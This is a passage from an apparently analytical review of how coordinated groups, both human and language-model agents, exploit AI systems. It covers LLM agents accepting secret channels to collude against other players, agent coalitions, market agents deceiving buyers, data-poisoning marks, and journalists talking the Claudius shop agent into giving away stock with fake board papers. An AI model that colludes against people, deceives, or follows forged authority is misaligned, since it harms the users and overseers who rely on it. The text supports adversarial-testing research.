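More self-play would have done little to fix such problems, because both sides had the same rules and the same gaps in what they could see. Developers would have to change the program. The distinction between scripted and learned mistakes matters less to opponents, who can exploit both in a single plan. But to decide what to repair, developers have to work out whether each loss came from the policy, the code around it or the information it received.

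### Why other teams did not repeat the streak

The earlier calculation of shared search assumed that once one member of a group finds an exploit, everyone can use it. That was probably wrong in Dota 2, because the split-pushing plan required players to watch several lanes, escape pursuers and agree on when to attack, all in real time. A team would not gain those skills by reading about the plan on a forum.

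GamesBeat reported that the players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of about 6,500 on the game's own scale. At the time, OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so most of the winners were exceptional players. Brockman had wondered whether people would find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win, and these ratings suggest that they didn't.

Suppose a published plan wins 80% of games for the best 1% of teams and never works for anyone else. If every team learned the plan, people's overall win rate would still be only 0.8%. The average could therefore stay low long after the plan was public. Ways of exploiting the one-on-one bot seem to have spread more easily, because a player could pull creeps without exceptional aim or timing. The ring attack on Go programs also spread to other players, who had time to think between moves.

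Time also limited the teams in the Arena, which played an average of 2.3 games each, while the Capture the Flag testers practised on one map for six hours. A game of Dota 2 often lasts more than half an hour, so teams had little time in four days to read about a plan, practise it and try again. Most players were also new to the 17-hero version. Many people played in the Arena, but few teams spent long looking for weaknesses, and a month of access could have produced a very different record.

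The Arena also had no comparison group. Every team could read the forums, so the results don't show how many games people would have won without them. The ten-win team may have built its plan from other people's reports or worked most of it out alone. The event does show that a group of skilled players could reliably beat this fixed agent.

### A weakness or just a better opponent

OpenAI later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of OpenAI Five's training setup and about a fifth of the original computation. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five was therefore highly exploitable in the technical sense, even though the public had rarely beaten it.

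Rerun learned to play Dota 2 well in general. Its wins show that much stronger play was possible, but they don't identify a specific weakness in OpenAI Five's strategy or show whether Rerun itself would have resisted the split-pushing team. To find that out, a developer would have to test Rerun against that team or other players who knew the plan.

The same question arises with the Street Fighter agents described earlier, all of which human players could beat. Street Fighter is a two-player game, so these wins didn't depend on teamwork. The agents weren't especially strong, so a person could have beaten them through better ordinary play. There would be clearer evidence of a particular weakness if a player repeatedly beat the best agent but lost to agents that the best agent usually beat.

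## Controlled experiments with groups of language-model agents

Most AI agents now in use run on language models. They negotiate, trade and schedule in ordinary language, so researchers can't calculate a best response from a game tree. But researchers can stage group attacks on them cheaply, because other language models can play the attackers. The experiments in *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 19 models and cost about $2,000 in total.

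Research of this kind is new. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, noted in April that earlier work on how coalitions form had not covered agents that plan with language models.

### Collusion defined by results

A tester can't rely on finding an agreement in the agents' messages. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe an environment in which agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In 2023, Jack Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition that looks only at results. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use it in this form:

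- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j
- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i

Here π is the set of all players' policies in a baseline without collusion, π′ is the set under test, and U is a player's expected return. There must be at least two colluders and one victim, and no player can be both. A stricter version also requires π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, which Zeng and Rudzicz did not check.

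Ann and Ben's plan in the coin game meets the basic definition. Two players who separately learned to profit from a third would also meet it, but a group that accepts a loss to hurt someone else does not.

### A secret tool for two players out of four

In two four-player games, Zeng and Rudzicz offered language models two tools for colluding, a private message channel and a set of private strategic hints. A player who accepted a tool chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

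In the standard offer, the researchers told the models that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted each tool, the channel and the hints, in at least 98% of 100 to 500 offers. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each accepted the neutrally described channel in all 50 trials.

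These rates show only how willing the models were to collude. To measure how much harm they could do, the researchers had four small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, play both games. They ran each condition three times and gave a pair its tool partway through each run.

In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong risks elimination. In Cleanup, players score by collecting apples, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. A player can also "zap" a neighbour, who then can't move or collect apples for five steps.

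| Game and tool | Colluders' average score, before and after | Other players' average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, no tool | 8.4, 8.7 | 3.9, 3.9 |
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3, 31.8 | 3.0, 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.9, 21.9 | 2.4, 3.1 |
| Cleanup, no tool (comparison for channel) | 6.3, 6.0 | 5.3, 5.8 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8, 5.9 | 5.5, 0.3 |
| Cleanup, no tool (comparison for hints) | 5.8, 5.6 | 5.8, 6.3 |
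| Cleanup, hints | 6.4, 6.6 | 6.2, 0.1 |

In the rows without a tool, "colluders" means the same two players at the same points in the run.

Neither game clearly meets both parts of the definition. In Liar's Bar, the colluders' scores tripled with the channel, but the other players' average barely changed, from 3.0 before the pair received it to 3.1 after. Zeng and Rudzicz count these players as victims because they averaged 3.9 in the runs without a tool, but their scores were already below that before the pair received the channel.

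The scoring rules may explain how the colluders gained so much without taking points from anyone. Players earn two points for letting an honest claim pass and two for emptying their hand unchallenged. When the colluders had the channel, their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, so they had many more chances to earn these points. A control in which players challenged less often, without a partner, would show how much of the gain came from collusion.

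In Cleanup, the other players lost almost everything, while the colluders' average scores did not change significantly. The colluders who used the channel zapped in 65% of their actions both before and after they received it. They probably did more damage because they stopped zapping each other and aimed at the other two players instead.

Games within a run share a history, so Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory. But the harm in Cleanup was so large and consistent that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Its effect size, Cliff's delta, was −0.97 with the channel and −1.00 with the hints, where −1 means every score after the change was lower than every score before it. A tester who required the colluders to profit could miss this harm, but the measure from the section on game theory would include it.

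### Coalitions inside a team

A coalition can also form among agents that are supposed to share a goal. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents divided up software tickets, scheduled meetings or managed hospital patients and supplies. The agents discussed the task and then chose their actions. The researchers had an explicit formula for the team's reward, so they could calculate what other choices would have earned. They used three measures:

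- Overall regret is the best possible team reward minus the reward the team earned.
- Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. An agent's regret here is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice.
- The judge score, from 0 to 5, is a language model's rating of how collusive the messages look.

Coalition advantage can miss an important kind of harm, in which a coalition takes away an agent's better options. In an invented example, an agent would earn 10 from one ticket and 2 from another. A coalition claims the first ticket, and the penalty for claiming it too would cancel the reward, so the agent takes the second. It earns 8 less because of the coalition, but its regret is zero because it made the best choice still available.

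In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They tested each of the 19 models on ten versions of the task, with and without the channel. The channel raised the judge score by an average of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no clear effect on what the agents did.

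Advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If it had been equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would have risen in 11 or more about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, advantage rose in 15 models, and a result of 15 or more would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan in their messages to collude but often don't act on the plan. A tester who read only the messages would overestimate the harm from such agents.

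One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a rise in advantage when the researchers extended its test to 50 versions of the task. The average rise was 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model for the extended test because it already looked unusual, so the result needs to be replicated.

The harm a coalition could do also depended on its members' roles. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared supplies. When the researchers told these coalitions to damage the team even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for the other coalitions with this agent. Coalitions of only department agents generally did less damage because they had fewer ways to interfere.

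Another experiment varied the number of attacking agents that repeated the same false claim about one victim, such as that it was away all week and couldn't attend meetings. The other agents' belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of attackers, but the team's total reward was less sensitive to that number. A team total can hide a large loss to one member, so tests like this should also report the victim's own result.

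### Training against exploitation and collusion

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, tried to train agents to avoid these problems. Their method, SEPO, scores a policy π as

J(π) = u(π) − λₑ e(π) − λ_c c(π) − λₓ x(π)

Here u is the agent's payoff, e is its exploitability, c is how often it joins harmful coordination when a partner invites it to, and x is the cost to others. The λ values set the size of each penalty. The collusion penalty discourages the agent from colluding, but it doesn't train the agent to withstand collusion by other players.

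SEPO's exploitability is an average over a chosen pool E of hostile opponents:

e(π) = (1/|E|) Σ over o in E of [ u(o, π) − u_fair ]

The term u(o, π) is what opponent o earns against the agent, and u_fair is a reference payoff for a fair or passive game. If four opponents gain nothing and a fifth gains 2, the average is 0.4, although the worst result in the pool is 2. An opponent outside the pool might gain more. In the formula as written, one opponent's loss can also cancel another's gain, so the score can be zero even when some opponents gain.

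The researchers trained two models with about 4 billion parameters on five kinds of two-player game and tested them over 20 episodes per opponent. In two-player Kuhn poker, Qwen 3.5-4B's exploitability by this measure fell from 0.705 to zero partway through training, then rose to 0.847 by the end. In a negotiation game, Gemma 4's exploitability rose from 0.06 to 6.03 after training on examples of expert play, and SEPO then reduced it to 0.14. Its average payoff rose at both stages, from 6.04 to 7.05 and then to 10.93. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so a tester could estimate how often the model takes each action and check whether a model with zero exploitability against the pool also has close to zero against all possible opponents.

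It's unclear how much the penalties contributed to these gains. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and rewards those that beat the group's average. A penalty that is the same for every attempt lowers each score and the average equally, so it has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this and write that they calculate exploitability separately for each attempt. But the algorithm in the paper subtracts one shared penalty, which would cancel out.

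### Contests and simulated markets

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that placed agents among unfamiliar players in situations such as haggling and labour disputes. In "resident" games, copies of the tested agent were in the majority, as in the Diplomacy tests of one exploiter against six copies. In "visitor" games, the tested agent was in the minority. Agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

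The visitor games could be used to test one agent against a group, but the organisers designed them to measure cooperation. They chose the other players' strategies so that the tested agent could succeed by finding opportunities for mutual gain. Replacing those players with a group that had agreed to exploit the visitor would make the games an adversarial test.

Experiments with simulated markets come closer to exploitation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) built second-hand markets with 100 trading agents and told 20 of them to exploit the others. Across five models and three markets, these agents earned an average of $33 a week, compared with $20 under ordinary instructions. Most of the increase came from selling items they never had. In 33.4% of their agreed sales, up from 15.4%, both sides confirmed the sale as complete even though the item was unavailable or the seller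 had overstated its condition.

The experiment compared ordinary, deadline and adversarial instructions, but it didn't compare coordinated sellers with sellers acting separately. A tester could do this fairly easily by starting two copies of a saved market, giving the 20 sellers in one copy a shared notebook, and checking whether they exploited buyers more successfully. Sellers who shared notes about which buyers accept which stories would be coordinating their search, a kind of coordination that the secret-channel experiments didn't isolate.

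Agents may also find weaknesses in a market's rules without being told to look for them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that sellers often planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity, with a detection rate of 63%. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes another simulated market, built partly to compare tactics such as persuasion and fake credentials. *SoK* points out that a single attacker can also imitate a group in such markets by creating several identities.

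### Can groups of models stand in for groups of people?

Language models can be bad at colluding. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' ticket experiments, a simple instruction to maximise the coalition's reward worked better than detailed encouragement to deceive and manipulate. In another, some persuasion tactics backfired because the colluders all went for the same ticket. Two people would probably avoid that mistake by deciding beforehand who takes which ticket. A target that withstands an attack by models may therefore still be vulnerable to people.

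Models may also refuse to attack. A tester who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use an "unfair" tool would see no collusion and might wrongly conclude that the target was safe. Mentioning an evaluator can have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the neutrally described channel in every trial when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, and in none when it did, even if the prompt said the evaluator couldn't see the decision. Before trusting a negative result, a tester should check that the attackers tried to attack.

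Most of the coalitions in these experiments had only two members, and larger ones may be harder for models to form by themselves. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two simulated sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion on prices, while four took 542. Five sellers never reached it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. People who agree on a plan before they meet the agent don't have to discover one through repeated play, so these results probably understate what a larger organised group could do.

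The models also become outdated quickly. Zeng and Rudzicz tested newer models' willingness to collude, but their figures for harm come from small models released in 2024. A stronger target might notice the alliance in Cleanup and respond, but stronger attackers might plan around that response. Repeating the games with new models on only one side would not show whether improving the target or the attackers matters more.

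None of these experiments tested a group of people against a language-model agent. Zeng and Rudzicz leave games with human players to future work, and Arumugam and colleagues recommend testing against people before any real-world use. Even a small study with people could help show how far to trust the cheaper tests that use only models. Pairs of people could replace the colluding models in Cleanup, with the same tools and target models, and researchers could compare how much harm the human and model pairs did.

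## Deployed systems that groups of people have exploited

People have also coordinated against automated systems in everyday use, pushing up fares on ride-hailing apps, blocking driverless taxis and talking AI shopkeepers into giving away their stock. These groups had motives of their own, which the language models in the previous section lacked. But nobody controlled the conditions or recorded every attempt, so it is often hard to tell how much the coordination achieved.

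### Drivers who logged off together

Ride-hailing apps raise fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. This surge pricing normally helps by drawing drivers to busy places. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, triggered it on purpose. According to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers waited in a parking lot for the evening rush. Several times a night, they turned off their Uber and Lyft apps for a minute or two so the software registered a shortage, then turned them back on once the fare was high enough.

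*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who explained that the drivers knew when planes would land and logged off five minutes earlier. The surge then reached $10 or $12, and sometimes $19.

Drivers have to coordinate for this trick to work, because if only one driver out of 150 logs off, the app still has 149 to offer. Passengers paid the higher fares, and Uber and Lyft may even have earned more from each ride if they took their usual share.

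It's unclear how much of the surge the drivers caused. A planeload of passengers who all want a ride at once would probably raise fares anyway. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare those fares with fares after similar flights on nights when the drivers stayed online, and only the companies had the data.

Lyft responded that it could remove drivers who manipulated prices. Uber told Youn that the practice was not widespread and that the company had rules and technical safeguards against it. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher who had found similar attempts in 2016 and 2017, assumed that Uber could probably tell an artificial surge from a real one.

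### Couriers who refused cheap orders

DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, offers each order to a driver, who can decline it. Two drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when a driver declined, the app offered the order to someone else for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to refuse anything under $7, at a time when the company's minimum was $3. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). The campaign combined both kinds of coordination, since members learned from the group how the app raised its offers and then had to refuse orders together.

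Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, built a model of the campaign. The platform offers each order to a random available driver. Drivers outside the campaign accept any price, while participants decline anything below the threshold, and each refusal raises the pay by a fixed step. The campaign's founders guessed that the step was around 25 cents, so an order that started at $3 would need 16 refusals to reach $7. If a fraction q of the available drivers take part, and q stays the same from one offer to the next, the average increase in dollars is

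0.25 × (q + q² + … + q¹⁶)

This comes to 3 cents if 10% of drivers take part, 25 cents if 50% do, $1.83 if 90% do, and $4 if all do. A former moderator told Bloomberg News, "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work." By this calculation she was roughly right, because a single driver who accepts low-paying orders can keep the price from rising.

The campaign also has a free-rider problem. A driver who declines an order loses it and raises the pay for whoever accepts it next. In a model by Sigg and colleagues, the strategy always raised drivers' average earnings, but an individual driver was better off joining only when drivers were scarce or in slight surplus. The researchers suggest that drivers work in shifts to reduce the surplus.

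The forum's moderators tried to solve the problem by suspending members who questioned the $7 rule. The moderator quoted above said she had suspended hundreds of people before she left over what she called a toxic atmosphere. DoorDash rewarded drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers, while Levy declined about 99%. The company also hid part of the tip, which made it harder for drivers to know which orders to refuse.

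Members said that they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. DoorDash reported more than 6 million drivers in 2022, so the forum's members were under 1% of them. The share in a small area could have been much higher, and the model depends on the local share. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, pointed out that the company could also recruit new drivers with bonuses. Newcomers would not know the plan, so q would fall.

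### Crowds and driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, operated in 11 major American cities by August 2026. In July 2025, 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) describes the event from posts by its organiser, the software engineer Riley Walz. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the next morning. Hong (2026) gives a similar account in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* but got no comment from the company.

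The participants gained only entertainment, and together they paid about $250 in fees if all 50 cars charged them. A measure based on the group's gain would therefore not capture the disruption.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that any car drove badly. Each order was normal, and the trouble arose because Waymo accepted 50 of them for one street. Walz thought Waymo had handled the prank well and compared the situation to the end of a big concert. If he was right, the company may already have had a procedure for sudden crowds, and the prank triggered it without such an event.

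In 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel spread a video showing how to disable an empty driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its hood. The group said in the video that "anyone can do it" (Fortune, 2023). It was protesting against plans to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand their services in San Francisco. Spreading the video was coordination in search, because a person who had seen it could stop a car alone.

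The cone trick required almost no skill, so it could spread much more easily than the plan behind the ten-game streak in Dota 2. The video later disappeared from TikTok, but people kept sharing it on other platforms. Removing the original description of such a simple method does little to protect the cars.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a language model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Anthropic reported that it was good at finding suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful items. But employees persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee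 pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

Customers could see what Claudius had conceded to others and ask for the same, so one customer's discount could help the next. They did not have to plan this together.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic found these procedures among the most useful changes. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

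The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

One employee gained the influence of a large group by claiming to speak for it. During a vote on the manager's name, the employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed this without evidence. The confusion grew when Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to step in.

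In November 2025, after months of testing Claudius, Anthropic's employees were losing interest, so the company offered the agent to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Joanna Stern's account of the three-week trial, republished by To Vima, the Slack channel at first had only a handful of journalists, and the agent stuck to its rules. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 people.

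Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. It declared a day when everything was free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices fell to zero. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, which it gave away.

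After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version with the manager. It rejected price cuts for a while. Then Long produced fake papers in which a board of directors suspended the manager's powers and ended all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again.

Stern put the loss at more than $1,000. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* gives a lower figure in its headline and reports that the agent started with $1,000. The journalists returned the PlayStation, which may explain part of the difference.

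It is hard to judge how far this was a group effort. Stern writes that colleagues worked on Claudius in small groups and "collectively tried to outsmart" it, but she credits the decisive tricks to individuals. The zero prices applied to everyone, so the others didn't need to repeat the tricks, whereas in a game each player who learns of an exploit still has to carry it out.

The customers also shared a single conversation with the agent. Its network stayed fixed, but its behaviour depended on a growing history of messages. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that this history might have filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and made it lose track of its goals. If so, each customer could make the agent easier for the others to exploit just by talking to it. The increase from a handful of users to nearly 70 doesn't show whether this happened,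 because the larger group also brought more ideas and attempts. A fair comparison would give the same number of journalists separate copies of the shop.

Anthropic arranged these tests, using a model with fewer safeguards than its public products. The models dated from 2025. Andon Labs has since given an agent more to manage. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how the agent, Mona, received a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm.

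### Agents that shop for their users

Personal agents that spend money give sellers a similar opportunity. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine AI models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models fell for a plainly fake offer on 37% of the trips, though Claude Opus never did. Also in November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that AI tools were steering real shoppers towards shops that scammers had built with AI.

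Neither case shows that a group was involved. The first was a test, and scammers who use similar methods may have no contact with each other. But because models differ, sellers who shared their results could find out which fake pages work on which models. That knowledge would be valuable because a page that fools a model once may fool it again when it acts for thousands of other customers.

### How a group can steer a system that learns

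The systems described so far either followed fixed rules or ran on a network that did not learn from its customers. Many online platforms retrain their models on user data, which gives groups another way to exploit them. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when some users agree to change their own data so that the platform learns what they want it to.

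Suppose a freelance platform trains a classifier to recognise skilled programmers from their profiles. A group of freelancers whose profiles are labelled "skilled" in the training data all add the same unusual mark to them. If the classifier learns to connect the mark with the label, it will label anyone who uses the mark as skilled.

Let α be the group's share of the data. The platform sees a mixture of the group's altered profiles, with distribution P*, and ordinary profiles, with distribution P₀:

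P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the share of ordinary profiles that already look like marked ones. The group's success S(α) is the probability that the classifier gives the desired label to a random profile after someone adds the mark. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result, if the classifier is the best possible one for the data it sees,

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

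For any marked profile x, the group contributes copies in proportion to αP*(x), all with the desired label. Ordinary users contribute copies in proportion to (1 − α)P₀(x), and at worst all of these have some other label. The best classifier picks the more common label, so it can fail the group only on profiles where αP*(x) is no greater than (1 − α)P₀(x). Dividing this inequality by α and summing it over those profiles gives a total failure rate of at most ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

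The table applies the formula to an imaginary platform with 100,000 profiles.

| Size of group | Guaranteed success if 1 in 10,000 ordinary profiles has the mark | Guaranteed success if 1 in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 100 | 90% | none |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

A small group can succeed if it chooses a mark that almost nobody else uses. If the mark is common, the group has to outweigh all the ordinary users who have the mark but a different label. These guarantees are for the worst case, so a group may do better.

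In an experiment, Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model on 25,000 of 29,783 real résumés from a freelance platform to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. They inserted a rare dash character every 20 words in some of the training résumés and changed those résumés' labels to a chosen skill, then added the character to every résumé in the test set. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data, was enough to control the model's output consistently.

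Real users often can't choose their own labels, so in a second version the researchers altered only the text of résumés that already had the chosen skill. They had to alter about 10% of those résumés, or 1% to 5% of all the data depending on the skill, for the model to reliably include the skill among its tags. The model still did not consistently rank the skill first.

Longer training made the model easier for the group to steer, because it learned the planted pattern more thoroughly along with everything else. A platform could therefore become more vulnerable to the group while improving its accuracy on ordinary résumés. The theory also guarantees the group the most success against a perfect classifier. In 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected the analysis of imperfect classifiers, but the correction doesn't affect the formula above.

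The experiment used a stored dataset, and nobody tried the strategy on the live platform. A company that noticed the odd character could delete it before training. The group would then need a subtler mark that was still rare among other users, such as a particular habit of phrasing.

### Who would join

A group benefits from influencing a classifier only if the classifier's decisions affect its members. *Performative Prediction* gives an example in which a platform promotes whatever its classifier approves, and promotion adds β to a seller's revenue. If the mark doesn't affect sales, each member of the group gains S(α) × β on average, where S(α) is the group's success rate. With a 90% success rate and promotion worth $100, the average gain is $90.

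People who stay out may benefit too, as the DoorDash drivers found. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that outsiders get a fraction γ of the members' benefit. Joining is then worthwhile if S(α) − c is greater than γS(α), which means

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

If joining costs 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, a self-interested person gains by joining only if the group's success rate is already above 50%. Until the group reaches that rate, it needs members who will accept a loss for a while, or someone to pay them. Once it passes that rate, everyone has a reason to join and the group can sustain itself.

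*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the theory to music recommendations. Changing one playlist did little to promote a song, but many coordinated changes had a real effect and left other users' recommendations largely intact. Participants needed little technical skill and could get the information they needed from public web pages. A platform that monitored only its average quality of service might not notice such a campaign.

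The formula assumes that the group knows ξ, which real users usually don't. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can pool their data to estimate their chances of success in advance. Its results imply that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, presumably because the same share of users is a larger group there and can make better estimates.

Several groups may also act on one platform at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers cases such as one group promoting an artist while another tries to reduce a different artist's audience. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues derive guarantees that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.

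One possible defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under this kind of training. Limiting each person's effect may not be enough to stop a group. Under the basic definition, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but the limit for k people is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one person can raise a probability by at most about 11%, while the limit for 100 people is a factor of about 22,000, which is practically no protection. The noise may still make the group's task harder than this limit suggests.

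### What incident reports leave out

The largest collection of cases comes from Sigg and colleagues, who found 30 by searching forums, social media, news stories and research papers. In eight, people only shared information, such as how a platform calculated ratings. In 21, they carried out a joint strategy, and in one, truck drivers who resisted electronic monitoring did both. Amazon couriers hung phones in trees to get an advantage in delivery offers that depended on location, and a band asked fans to play 31-second tracks of silence on Spotify to earn it royalties. One case involves a system that existed only in theory, and several involve simple rules rather than AI.

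We can't estimate how often groups succeed from a collection like this, because we don't know how many groups tried. Suppose 1,000 groups try to exploit AI systems and 20 succeed. If journalists report half the successes and 1% of the failures, the public record will contain ten successes and about ten failures. Anyone estimating the success rate from that record would get about 50%, when the true rate is 2%.

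Some successes may also go unreported. Drivers who make money from a trick have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity may lead the company to fix the weakness or close their accounts. Companies may also prefer not to disclose these cases. The success rate among known attempts may therefore be higher than the true rate, even if the known cases leave out many successes.

Even the well-documented cases lack basic information.

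| Case | What is known about numbers | Main source of the evidence | Comparison needed to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport log-offs | 120 to 150 drivers in the lot, but not how many logged off | Drivers and a television station | Similar flights without a log-off |
| #DeclineNow | 40,000 forum members, but not how many refused orders | Drivers and reporters | Pay in similar areas with few participants |
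| Driverless taxis | 50 people | The organiser's posts | Waymo's response to an ordinary crowd |
| Newsroom shop | Nearly 70 people with access, but not how many tried to exploit it | A journalist who took part | Separate shops for separate customers |

Intent is often uncertain as well. Fifty people leaving a concert might send Waymo the same orders as fifty pranksters. Drivers who each decide that a $3 delivery isn't worth the petrol will refuse it just as members of a campaign would. A company can see from its logs that people acted alike, but usually not whether they had agreed to. People also disagree about what counts as abuse. Lyft treated the airport log-offs as possible fraud, while a drivers' group told Youn that drivers were working within the companies' terms to earn enough to live on.

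Events that record every attempt avoid some of these problems. The ten-game streak against OpenAI Five is informative partly because OpenAI also counted the thousands of games that people lost. Public contests in attacking AI agents can likewise show how often attacks succeed, if the organisers publish failures as well as successes. However, contestants may try harder, or try different things, than people who come across an agent in everyday life.

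## Designing adversarial tests for agents that will face coordinated people

Companies and government institutes already test AI agents with human attackers, but the attackers usually work alone.

### What current tests cover

Adversarial testing of this kind, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, is commonly called red-teaming. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has not agreed on what such tests should cover, how to structure them or how to assess the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. The review sorts these differences into thirteen dimensions, but has no separate dimension for whether attackers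 work alone or together.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies helped design. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, and success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

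The competition had many attackers but didn't test joint attacks. In each scenario, one attacker controlled part of one source of data and the agent took a single turn, so two people could not plant matching lies in an email and a web page. The $40,000 in prizes may also have discouraged participants from sharing attacks that worked.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked on, argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to particular targets. It discusses how attacks carry over from one model to another, but not how teams might work together.

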